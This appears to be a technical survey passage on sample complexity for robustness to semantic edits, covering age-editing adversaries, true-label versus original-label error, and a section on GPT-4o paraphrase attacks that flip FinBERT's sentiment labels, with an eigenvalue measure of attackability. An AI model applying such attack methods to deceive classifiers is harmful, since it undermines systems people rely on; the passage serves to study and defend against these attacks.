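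If some member of H is right on the whole orbit of every image in the data, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of orbits. This dimension is the largest number of orbits that H can label in every possible way with one label per orbit. It is at most v and can be much smaller. For example, if 100 upright photographs have four rotations each and a network can label all 400 images in any way, v is 400 and the VC dimension of orbits is 100.

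When the edits form a group, robustness to all of them requires no extra data. Before classifying an image, the learner can replace it with a fixed representative of its orbit, the set of images the edits can turn it into, so no edit changes the answer. Few semantic edits form a group, though. If an editor can age a face by at most ten years, using it twice can exceed the limit. Small pixel changes, if repeated, can turn any image into any other, so treating them as a group would put every image in one orbit and give them all the same label.

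Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images, doesn't always reach this optimum. Shao and colleagues showed that augmentation can need arbitrarily many examples even when the VC dimension of orbits is zero. Augmentation uses the invariance of the training images but not that of the test image.

Augmentation can even hurt when no member of H is invariant. In one example, land birds always appear on land and water birds on water, and H contains only two classifiers, which both use the background to label the bird. One photograph is enough to choose the right classifier. After augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds with the same label. If the learner can't tell which images are original, it can't tell which classifier is right, and it has to memorize the birds one by one.

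An adversary who can swap backgrounds reverses this conclusion. Both classifiers in H then have a robust error of 100%, and the single photograph that was enough for ordinary accuracy no longer helps. The augmented images correctly show that the background is unreliable, and the team needs a different H.

### One transformation for every image

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) analyses an adversary who picks one transformation T from a family and applies it to the whole distribution. The learner has to keep the error low for the worst T. Fog over a city is a change of this kind, because it affects all of a car's photographs that day. Other adversaries can choose an edit separately for each image, like a person who picks the most suitable glasses to fool a face classifier.

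This adversary is weaker than one who chooses a transformation for each image. Suppose an editor has 100 settings, and each fools the classifier on a different 1% of images. Any single setting causes 1% error, but an adversary who can match settings to images causes 100% error. The two adversaries are equally strong only if the family also contains rules that pick the worst edit for each image.

The learner chooses the member of H with the lowest training error under the worst single T. It uses on the order of (w + log(1/δ))/α² examples, where w is the VC dimension of the class of all compositions of a transformation followed by a classifier. Montasser and colleagues showed that w can be arbitrarily large even when v = 1, and that proper learners can't always avoid this dependence on w.

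For linear transformations, w is often no larger than v. If a classifier starts with an unrestricted linear layer, a linear transformation followed by that layer is another linear layer, so the combined class contains no new classifiers. The paper also applies this argument to convolutional networks, but their first layer shares its weights across the image. A rotation followed by a convolution needn't be another convolution, so the argument is less clear there.

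For neural networks that transform images, w grows at most in proportion to the total depth times the total number of weights, up to a logarithmic factor. If the classifier and the generator are the same size and the adversary may choose all the generator's weights, this bound is about four times the bound for the classifier alone. If the generator's weights are fixed, it adds only k adjustable attribute values, and the bound roughly doubles because of the extra depth.

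If the family of transformations is finite, a guarantee against one transformation at a time implies a weaker guarantee against transformations chosen separately for each image. The robust error is at most the sum of the errors for all the settings. For the grid of three attributes with 1,331 settings, guaranteeing a robust error of 1% this way requires an error below 0.00075% for each setting.

### A data budget for a semantic problem

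A team that wants a face classifier to withstand ageing may need labelled photographs, pairs of original and aged faces, and queries to an attacker. The table lists the bounds for the realizable case, ignoring constants.

| What the team collects | Purpose | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | Train a classifier for a known edit set or a nested family | (v + log(1/δ))/α |
| Labelled images | Train with a perfect attacker as the only source of edits | v·v*²/α, up to logarithms |
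| Labelled images | Train against one imperfect attacker | λ log(λ/δ)/α |
| Paired images | Train the generator | None from Wong and Kolter |
| Paired images | Choose the radius for a fixed generator | 299 for 99% coverage with 95% confidence |
| Queries | Train with a perfect attacker | λ times a polynomial in v and v* |
| Queries | Train against one imperfect attacker | λ log(λ/δ)/α |

For halfspaces on an embedding of 512 numbers, the bound for a known edit set was about 51,000 labelled photographs at a robust error of 1%. If the team learns the edit set from pairs, this figure applies only to the learned set. Up to 1% of alterations like those in the pairs may fall outside the radius, so the total error on such alterations is at most 2% if the decoder reproduces the rest exactly. There is no corresponding bound for an adversary who looks for edits that the generator missed.

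Queries can partly fill that gap, since every successful attack produces a new pair that the current classifier gets wrong. Testing also needs far fewer queries than training. If a perfect attacker fails on all 299 fresh photographs in a test, the classifier's robust error is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever v, λ and k are. A human attacker who needs a minute per photograph would finish this test in about five hours, while the 77,000 attacks in the earlier training example would take about 160 eight-hour days.

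## Edits that change the correct answer

If an edit makes a 37-year-old look 42, a classifier that sorts faces into "under 40" and "40 or over" has two defensible answers: the age group of the person in the original photograph, or that of the face in the edited image. The definition of robust error used so far always uses the original label. The choice rarely matters for small pixel changes because people see the same thing in both images, a condition that *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls truth proximity. It can matter a great deal when the edit changes age, hair or weather, including for how much data a learner needs.

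### Two ways to count a mistake

Let c be the correct classifier, which gives every input its true label, whether or not someone has altered it. The two definitions for a classifier f are

original-label error = P[ f(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in U(x) ],

true-label error = P[ f(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x) ].

Theorists also call these two definitions "corrupted-instance" and "error-region." *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists a third, prediction change, which depends only on whether the alteration changes the classifier's answer, regardless of whether the answer is right.

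Suppose ages are spread evenly between 20 and 60, and an editor can make a face look up to five years younger or older. The classifier estimates the apparent age without error and outputs "40 or over" if that age is at or above some threshold.

| Threshold for "40 or over" | Error on unaltered faces | Original-label error | True-label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (correct) | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 40.1 | 0.25% | 25% | 25.25% |
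| 42 | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| None: always "40 or over" | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

The correct classifier has an original-label error of 25% because the editor can move anyone aged 35 to 45 across the boundary. Every threshold from 35 to 45 has the same original-label error, so this measure can't distinguish the correct classifier from one whose threshold is four years off. If the editor can shift ages by more than ten years, no threshold does better than labeling everyone as 40 or over.

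The correct classifier can do worse than a constant one. For example, suppose inputs are random strings of bits, the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and the adversary may flip one bit. The correct classifier's original-label error is 50%, while a classifier that always answers 0 has an error of 12.5%. Gourdeau proved that the constant classifier has the lower error for every rule of this type, whatever the number of bits.

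Either kind of error can be larger than the other. Suppose the faces are aged 20 to 30 and 50 to 60, the correct boundary is 35, and the editor can shift ages by nine years. A threshold of 40 then has an original-label error of zero and a true-label error of 20%, while a threshold of 35 has an original-label error of 20% and a true-label error of zero.

### Which label matters

The right definition depends on what the label describes. If a teenager edits a selfie to look older and get past an online age check, the correct answer is still the teenager's real age, so the original label still applies. If the task is to find pictures of older people in an archive, the label should reflect how old the face looks in the altered picture.

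Original-label error is also much easier to measure, because it needs only the dataset's labels and the classifier's predictions, while true-label error requires labels for altered inputs, which a dataset normally doesn't contain. Original-label error makes sense even when no function c determines the labels.

The main argument for true-label error is that the correct classifier always has zero error, so robustness and accuracy can't conflict. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that some reported trade-offs between the two are an illusion, created by counting a change to the input as adversarial even when it changes the true label.

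### One editable attribute can be too many

In the age example, true-label error is very hard to reduce with more data. With 10,000 photographs, the gap between the oldest person labelled "under 40" and the youngest labelled "40 or over" is about three days on average. A threshold anywhere in that gap classifies almost all unaltered faces correctly. But unless the threshold is exactly 40, the editor can give anyone aged 35 to 45 an apparent age between the threshold and 40, so the true-label error is still at least 25%. More photographs narrow the gap but don't close it. If ages came only in whole years, the problem would disappear once the learner had seen a 39-year-old and a 40-year-old, and 146 photographs would include both with 95% probability.

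Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, showed that whole numbers don't help in general. Their inputs are strings of d bits, or yes-or-no attributes. Suppose two of the bits record grey hair and reading glasses, and in the data these always agree. The correct label is a copy of one of them, but the learner can't tell which, because both rules fit any amount of data perfectly. If an adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. Its true-label errors under the two rules therefore add up to at least 1, so for one of the rules the error is at least one half. The adversary needs to control only one attribute, so a small k gives no protection here.

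The same thing happens for nearly every class of classifiers. If two classifiers agree on one input and disagree on another, changing the first input bit by bit into the second must at some step turn agreement into disagreement. If all the data sit at the last input where the two agree, the training set is the same whichever classifier is correct, yet flipping one bit gives an input where they disagree. The only exceptions are classes with at most two classifiers, and if there are two, they must disagree on every input. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for any other class, no learner can succeed under every distribution with a polynomial number of examples, and Gourdeau noted in a 2023 thesis that unlimited data would not help either.

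This doesn't contradict the distribution-free theorems of Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri, because those theorems use original-label error. Under that measure, the label of x is the right answer for every input in U(x), whereas under true-label error it is guaranteed to be right only for x.

### How many bits the adversary may flip

These impossibility proofs use distributions chosen to mislead the learner, so Gourdeau and colleagues also studied uniformly random bits. Their main class is the monotone conjunctions, which output 1 only if every bit in some chosen set is 1. Without an adversary, learning one takes on the order of d examples. The adversary may flip up to ε bits.

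Suppose the adversary can flip up to ε = 10 bits, and the correct answer is given by one of two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common. A random input satisfies at least one of them with a probability of about one in 500,000, so with 360,000 examples there is an even chance that every label is 0 and the examples don't show which conjunction is correct. In at least half of all inputs, ten or more of the second conjunction's 20 bits are already 1, and the adversary can flip the rest. The second conjunction is then 1, while the first is almost always still 0. The learner's expected true-label error is therefore at least about 12%, although always predicting 0 would be wrong on only one unaltered input in a million.

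Gourdeau's thesis turns this into a lower bound of 2^(κε) examples for any κ below 2, once ε is large enough. With κ close to 2, each extra bit in the adversary's budget multiplies the bound by nearly four. If ε grows faster than log d, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

If ε is at most of order log d, polynomially many examples are enough. The learner starts with the conjunction of all d bits and drops every bit that is 0 in some example labelled 1. If the correct conjunction is short, examples labelled 1 are common enough for the learner to find it exactly. If it is long, a random input almost always has more zeros among the conjunction's bits than the adversary can flip, so answering 0 is nearly always right. The threshold for monotone conjunctions is therefore log d. The same threshold holds for non-uniform distributions in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability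 by at most a constant factor.

Gourdeau found the same threshold for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules with a fixed number of conditions each. Some less stable classes are easier to learn robustly. A parity function changes its answer whenever one of its relevant bits flips, so two different parity functions disagree on a large share of inputs. A learner with low ordinary error must therefore have found the correct function exactly, so it can withstand any number of flips. For halfspaces, the threshold can't exceed log d because they include the monotone conjunctions, but the thesis left open whether the threshold is that high.

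### How a tiny error spreads in high dimensions

In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved lower bounds for a much wider range of inputs, including Gaussian ones. They first show that a learner with limited data must make errors in a small region of inputs, and then that an adversary can reach this region from almost anywhere.

For the colour image with d = 196,608, suppose every pixel is an independent standard normal number, so a typical image has length √d, or about 443. The correct classifier is a halfspace through the origin, and the learner has a million examples. Suppose two such halfspaces are tilted slightly apart, so that they disagree on one image in 100 million. With 99% probability, no training example falls where they disagree. The learner's classifier is then wrong on at least half of that region if the correct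 classifier is one of the two halfspaces rather than the other, so its ordinary error can be one in 200 million.

Without an adversary, an error rate of one in 200 million would normally be negligible. But high-dimensional distributions of this kind are concentrated, so most of the probability lies a short distance from even a rare set. For Gaussian inputs, by a classical inequality, a halfspace gains the least probability of all equally probable sets when we add every point within a fixed distance. A halfspace with a probability of one in 200 million begins 5.7 standard deviations from the centre, and extending it by a distance of 8.1 covers 99% of all images. An adversary with a Euclidean budget of 8.1, less than 2% of an image's length, can therefore raise the error from one in 200 million to 99%. By the same calculation, withstanding a budget of 20 would take more than about 10⁶⁷ examples.

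If the budget is a fraction ρ of the typical length and ρ shrinks as d grows, the number of examples needed is at least 2 to a power of order ρ²d. A learner that must withstand every budget growing more slowly than the length needs a number of examples exponential in d. For halfspaces, this holds for at least half of the possible correct classifiers. For monotone conjunctions on d bits, the argument requires slightly more than √d flips to rule out polynomial learning, while the argument of Gourdeau and colleagues requires only slightly more than log d.

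The concentration argument assumes the adversary can move in every direction, so it doesn't apply directly to an editor limited to a fixed set of three attributes. It also assumes that the correct boundary passes through a dense region of data. Diochnos and colleagues left open how many examples real images would require.

In the Gaussian example, original-label error gives a much lower sample complexity because the target is trivial. A budget of 8.1 can move almost every image across the true boundary, so the best achievable original-label error is about 50%, which a constant classifier achieves. The agnostic theorem of 2026 then guarantees nothing better. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody make this objection to positive results about original-label error at large budgets in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, a later version of the paper.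 They also cite work by Chen and colleagues (2020) on halfspaces trained to separate Gaussian clusters, where for some budgets the original-label error first falls and then rises as the training set grows.

### Asking about altered inputs

Gourdeau proved that the log d threshold doesn't rise even if the learner can ask for the true labels of inputs near its training examples, one at a time, for instance by showing people edited photographs. For conjunctions that may also require some bits to be 0, with inputs drawn uniformly, 2^ε examples and 2^(ε−1) such questions are not enough, because each answer of 0 rules out too few of the possible conjunctions. With ε = 20, that is about a million examples and half a million questions.

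A stronger kind of query checks a whole classifier against the true labels of all inputs within some radius of a training example. It is the true-label counterpart of the perfect attacker.

Even these queries are useless in the worst case if their radius is smaller than ε. Suppose every training example is all zeros, and the correct classifier outputs 1 either whenever the first ε bits are all 1 or only when the first ε + 1 bits are. Both rules output 0 everywhere within the smaller radius, so no query can distinguish them, but they disagree on the input the adversary creates by flipping the first ε bits.

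When the query radius equals ε, learning becomes possible for any distribution. Conjunctions then take order (d + log(1/δ))/α examples and about as many queries. For other classes, Gourdeau bounds the number of queries by the number of examples times the Littlestone dimension λ. This bound gives no guarantee in the age example, because λ is infinite. The thesis gets a finite bound for linear classifiers by limiting the adversary's precision, so that an altered input counts as a mistake only if the classifier is wrong throughout a small ball around it.

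### Sets that stop at the true boundary

Another remedy is to forbid edits that change the true label. The adversary's set becomes

U_c(x) = { z in U(x) : c(z) = c(x) },

so the editor may age a 37-year-old to 39 but not to 42. The correct classifier then has zero robust error, and the label is the same before and after every permitted edit. Both *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) build this condition into their definitions of an adversarial change.

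The size of the set can vary between images. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) points out that a single radius for all inputs is a poor compromise. A large radius makes the sets around nearby inputs from different classes overlap, and a small one gives up robustness for inputs far from any boundary. The paper instead looks for the most robust classifier among those that match the best possible accuracy. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) similarly proposes that a classifier must give the same answer throughout the largest ball around an input on which the best possible classifier's answer is constant.

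This is more lenient than true-label error, because it doesn't count mistakes on edits that cross the boundary. In the first age example, the threshold of 42 has an error of 17.5% instead of 30%. In the example with a gap in the data, the threshold of 40 has zero error, even though it mislabels edited faces that look between 35 and 40.

The difficulty is that the sets depend on c, which the learner is trying to find. The 2021 paper on avoidability notes that its loss can't be straightforwardly estimated from a sample, and proposes a substitute. Without further information, learning can still be impossible. Suppose the label copies either the grey-hair bit or the glasses bit, and both bits are 1 in half the data and 0 in the other half. If the adversary may flip whichever bit does not determine the label, the learner's errors under the two rules still add up to at least 1.

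### What labels for the edits would buy

The 2026 theorems allow the permitted edits to differ from image to image, and their learners need the sets of permitted edits only for the training examples. If someone marks which edits of each training photograph preserve its label, and c belongs to H, the theorems apply to U_c, and on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α photographs are enough.

We can extend this to true-label error by adapting the counting proof of Hanneke and Shaeiri. Suppose the learner receives the true label of every permitted edit of each training photograph, and RERM picks a member of H that labels all these edits correctly. Every voter trained on a photograph then still correctly labels that photograph's witness, the edit that the vote mislabels. The witness may have a different label from the original photograph, but this doesn't change the number of patterns of correct and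 incorrect labels that H can produce on a fixed list of witnesses. So the same number of photographs is enough, for every perturbation map.

Gourdeau's bound for any learner that makes no robust mistakes on its training set replaces v with the VC dimension of a more complicated class. For halfspaces, v is d + 1, while the thesis gives an upper bound of order d³ for the other dimension.

In the age example, any photograph of someone within five years of 40 now shows exactly where the boundary lies, and 11 photographs are enough to include one with 95% probability. Without the extra labels, no number of photographs was enough.

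But the extra labelling can be a lot of work. For the 51,000 photographs in the earlier embedding example, labelling every combination of three attributes at 11 levels each would take 68 million judgements. For an attribute like age, where the true class changes at most once along the range, an annotator could instead mark that one point for each photograph. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) describes a way to test with less labelling, by limiting the size of the edits and accepting a small share of wrong labels. According to the paper, the only ways to avoid such errors completely are to have people label the altered images or to use only edits that can't change the true class.

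## Paraphrase attacks on a text classifier

When people can't label every altered input, a second model can check whether an edit has kept the meaning. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) attacked financial news classifiers by having the language model GPT-4o rewrite sentences, using embedding similarity to keep the rewrites close in meaning. They found that two leading sentiment classifiers, FinBERT and FinGPT, were highly vulnerable. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) built a mathematical model of such attacks and derived sample bounds for it.

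The setup uses two embeddings. The target embedding is the list of d_M numbers that the classifier computes just before its last layer. The reference embedding comes from another model and always has length 1. The adversary may use any rewrite whose reference embedding is within distance η of the original's, and tries to move the target embedding as far as possible. The budget η limits rewrites as ε limits pixel perturbations.

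### Two measures of the same rewrite

Sentences don't vary continuously, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari approximate the rewrites near one sentence by a vector u of q numbers. Each number is the amount of change in one paraphrase direction, such as a more formal verb or a different order of clauses. For small u, the target embedding moves by about J_M u and the reference embedding by about J_P u, where the matrices J_M and J_P (the Jacobians) contain the rates of change. The squared distances are uᵀAu for the target and uᵀBu for the reference, with

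A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P.

The adversary therefore maximizes uᵀAu while keeping uᵀBu at or below η². The maximum is η²λ\*, where λ\* is the largest number λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution. This number is the largest generalized eigenvalue of A and B, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call it the attackability index. (It is unrelated to the Littlestone dimension, also written λ.) The index doesn't depend on the coordinates chosen for the paraphrase directions, because changing coordinates transforms A and B in the same way.

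A small example has two directions. One unit of the first moves the target embedding by (2, 2, 0) and the reference by (2, 0). One unit of the second moves them by (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying out gives A the rows (8, 4) and (4, 5), and B the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The eigenvalues solve

(8 − 4λ)(5 − λ) − 16 = 4(λ − 1)(λ − 6) = 0,

so λ\* = 6, and the worst rewrite is a multiple of u = (1, 4). It moves the target embedding √6, or about 2.4, times as far as the reference. The first direction alone has a ratio of squared distances of 8/4 = 2 and the second alone has 5, so testing the directions one at a time would underestimate the adversary.

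### When the prediction flips

The classifier's answer is the sign of the score w·z + b, where z is the target embedding and w has length 1. Moving z changes the answer only if the movement has a large enough component along w. The score changes by about w·J_M u, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the largest change within the budget is η√Σ, where

Σ = wᵀSw and S = J_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀ.

If γ is the distance of the original score from zero, the adversary can flip the prediction exactly when η√Σ > γ, that is, when η exceeds Z = γ/√Σ. The robust error for linear edits in the Gaussian model came from the same comparison of a margin with the worst loss of score, but the set of edits there was the same for every image, while here S differs from sentence to sentence.

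In the small example, suppose γ = 0.6 and the score uses only the second entry of the target embedding. The score then changes by 2u₁. Since the budget requires 4u₁² + u₂² ≤ η², the change is at most η. A flip therefore requires a budget above 0.6. If the score uses only the first entry, it changes by 2u₁ + 2u₂, Σ is 5, and any budget above 0.27 is enough for a flip. Σ never exceeds λ\*, so η√λ\* ≤ γ rules out a flip for every w, which in this example guarantees safety only up to η = 0.245.

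### How many sentences are enough

For a classifier that is already fixed, the task is to estimate the share of sentences that an adversary can flip. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share in a random sample of n sentences is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true share, for all budgets η at once. About 18,400 sentences are enough to be within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Neither d_M nor q appears in the bound.

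If someone chooses the last layer using the same sentences, the estimate has to be accurate for every w and b. The bound becomes

C√( (v log(en) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant and v is the VC dimension of the flip conditions, not of the classifiers themselves. Squaring γ < η√Σ turns it into a polynomial inequality, and a standard theorem then gives v ≤ 2(d_M + 2)log₂(32e). For FinBERT, with d_M = 768, this is about 9,900. A simpler argument gives (d_M + 1)², or about 591,000. The number of paraphrase directions still doesn't matter.

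A flip isn't always an error, since it can correct a wrong prediction. The remaining bounds therefore use labels. They subtract the adversary's largest effect from the ordinary margin to get the adjusted margin

y(w·z + b) − η√(wᵀSw),

and count a robust error when this is zero or less. For all permitted w and b at once, the robust error is at most the share of training sentences with an adjusted margin of at most ρ, plus an extra term. The buffer ρ > 0 is a safety allowance. In the most general version, the extra term is

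C√( (d_ρ log²(CMn/ρ) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where M is the largest possible size of an adjusted margin. The fat-shattering dimension d_ρ is a relative of the VC dimension that counts only patterns in which each margin clears its reference level by at least ρ/8.

A more explicit version assumes that w has length at most W, b is at most B₀ in size, embeddings have length at most R, and λ\* is at most Λ. A covering number, like those for image edits, is then at most

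(1 + 4W(R + η√Λ)/t)^d_M · (1 + 4B₀/t)

at tolerance t, and the extra term is

C√( (d_M log(1 + CW(R + η√Λ)/ρ) + log(1 + CB₀/ρ) + log(1/δ)) / n ).

The effective radius R + η√Λ is the greatest length of an embedding plus the farthest the adversary can move it. Doubling this radius adds at most 0.7 per embedding dimension to the sum under the root, so the bound depends much more on d_M than on the geometry of the edits. If λ\* exceeds Λ for a fraction β of sentences, the bound still holds after adding β to it.

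The last bound removes d_M. If the trace of S, the sum of its diagonal entries, is at most T for every sentence, the extra term is

(C/ρ)·( √(W² + B₀²)·√((R² + 1)/n) + ηW√(T/n) ) + C√( log(1/δ)/n ).

The trace T adds up the adversary's effect in all directions, whereas λ\* measures only the worst one. Directions that don't move the target embedding add nothing to T. In the small example, T is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. T can be as large as qΛ, so ten times as many equally effective paraphrase directions can require ten times as many sentences to keep the second part of the bound small.

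In all three margin bounds, a larger budget or a more sensitive embedding also puts more training sentences below the buffer ρ, and extra data can't correct this.

The polynomial argument also works for robust error if we add a second inequality that expresses whether the original prediction is correct. A single run of RERM on the last layer then needs on the order of (d_M + log(1/δ))/α² sentences, so this linearized problem doesn't require the vote used in the general theorems of 2026.

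### The experiment on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the model on FinBERT, leaving its last layer unchanged. They used the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences labeled positive, negative or neutral. They drew 200 sentences on whose labels all annotators agreed and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences, as the reference embedding.

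They built the paraphrase directions in two ways. The first replaces each word with a weighted mixture of words and picks 32 random directions. The second treats each real rewrite from Leippold and Turetken's attack as a direction, with a median of 35 rewrites per sentence.

| | Word mixtures | Real rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 190 | 185 |
| Median ratio of λ\* to Σ | about 110 | about 30 |
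| Highest share flippable in the linear model | 76% | 97% |
| Highest share flipped by trying every rewrite | not applicable | 39% |

Most of the movement an adversary can cause in FinBERT's embedding therefore has little effect on its answer. Budgets depend on the square roots of λ\* and Σ, so the largest budget covered by the guarantee based on λ\* is typically 5 to 11 times smaller than the budget the linear model predicts is needed for a flip.

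The value Z ranked sentences well by vulnerability. In pairs where a rewrite within the median budget flips one sentence but not the other, Z ranks the flipped sentence as more vulnerable 91% of the time. The rank correlation between Z and the smallest budget that caused a flip was 0.58 over 184 sentences. It is hard to reconcile 184 sentences having a flipping rewrite with the 39% in the table, unless many of those rewrites exceeded the budgets in the search.

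This test is also easier than it looks, because Z was calculated from the target embeddings of the same rewrites whose effects it was then used to predict. A stricter test would calculate Z from half the rewrites and predict the effects of the other half.

The construction also explains much of the gap between 97% and 39%. The linear model represents each rewrite exactly, because each one is a direction. But the model's adversary can also add rewrites together or reverse one, and many of the results don't correspond to any actual sentence.

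FinBERT may also have been trained on some of the 190 test sentences. *FinBERT* (2019) reports that its training set contained 3,101 of the 4,845 PhraseBank sentences. Unless the test sentences exclude these, the classifier isn't independent of the sample, and the stated margin of error of about 10 percentage points doesn't apply to new sentences.

### When a finite search is enough

As with attacks on images, a failed search through a list of candidate rewrites is weak evidence of robustness. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a condition under which it is informative. Suppose every point within reference distance η − t of the original has a candidate within distance t of it. In the linear model, the best candidate then changes the score by at least (η − 2t)√Σ, compared with η√Σ for the continuous adversary. If t is a tenth of η, a failed search rules out any change of label within 80% of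 the budget η.

The number of candidates this takes grows exponentially with q. By comparing volumes, we find that at t = η/10, three directions need at least 9³ = 729 candidates and 32 directions need at least 9³², or about 3 × 10³⁰. The experiment had at most 40 per sentence. Searching only along the worst direction for a given w avoids the exponential growth, but it requires real sentences that lie along that line. At larger budgets, the largest gap between FinBERT's candidates on that line was typically 83% of the line's length.

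The real rewrites were also too far away for the linear prediction, which matched the actual change in score for word mixtures up to a budget of about 0.03. The nearest real rewrites were at about 0.25, eight times as far.

### An embedding in place of meaning

The reference embedding is meant to stop the adversary from changing a sentence's meaning, which in finance often depends on a number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure. The model that served as the reference for FinBERT placed the right answer closer to the question in 50.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

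Negation causes a similar problem. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models in *Sentence Smith* and found that a negated sentence was at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase in 29% of cases. For sentences changed with an antonym, it was 31%. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one model's similarity to the original is 0.94 for a paraphrase and 0.97 for the negated sentence, where 1 means identical. These similarities correspond to distances of 0.35 and 0.24, so a budget of 0.3 would allow the negation but not the paraphrase.

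As with edits of age, the model then counts some correct changes of answer as errors. Smaller shifts in meaning matter too. In *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (2013), which introduced the PhraseBank, pairs of annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative sentences, but only about 75% of the time when separating positive from neutral ones. A rewrite that changes FinBERT's label from positive to neutral might therefore change some human readers' labels too.

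If a change moves the target but not the reference embedding, B is singular and λ\* is infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to B. This makes the index finite, but for such a change its size depends on the amount added.

### Moving the method to image attributes

An image generator removes one approximation, because it already turns continuous attribute values into images. The k attribute values replace u, and backpropagation through the generator gives both Jacobians. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) describes the eigenvalue calculation for small pixel changes to which two vision models respond very differently, and extends it to more than two models. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same calculation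 to change the hair in generated faces while keeping a face-recognition embedding almost constant.

The reference embedding would have to suit the label. Face recognition is a reasonable reference if the classifier predicts who someone is, but not if it predicts age, because the same person can be 30 in one picture and 60 in another. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that the matrix corresponding to B is often singular, so an image version would need an additional limit on the attribute values.

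When the permitted range of each attribute is known, it could replace the reference embedding. With a cap η on the length of the attribute change, B is the identity matrix and the sample bounds still hold. T then limits the sum, over the k attributes, of the squared rate at which each one moves the target embedding. This sum grows at most in proportion to k, and attributes that barely affect the embedding add little to it.

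This analysis covers only the last layer. If training also changes the earlier layers, z and S change with them, and the bounds would have to account for the complexity of the whole network and its derivatives. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) has the same restriction because it bounds the robustness of a linear predictor by the robustness of the fixed representation it uses.

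Adding glasses is also a large change, and the analysis covers only small ones. When Balakrishnan and colleagues followed one direction in a straight line, the face's identity drifted more than when they recalculated the direction at every step. Bounds for edits that large would need either a limit on how sharply the embeddings curve or a grid search over attribute values, and the grid search is practical only for a few attributes.
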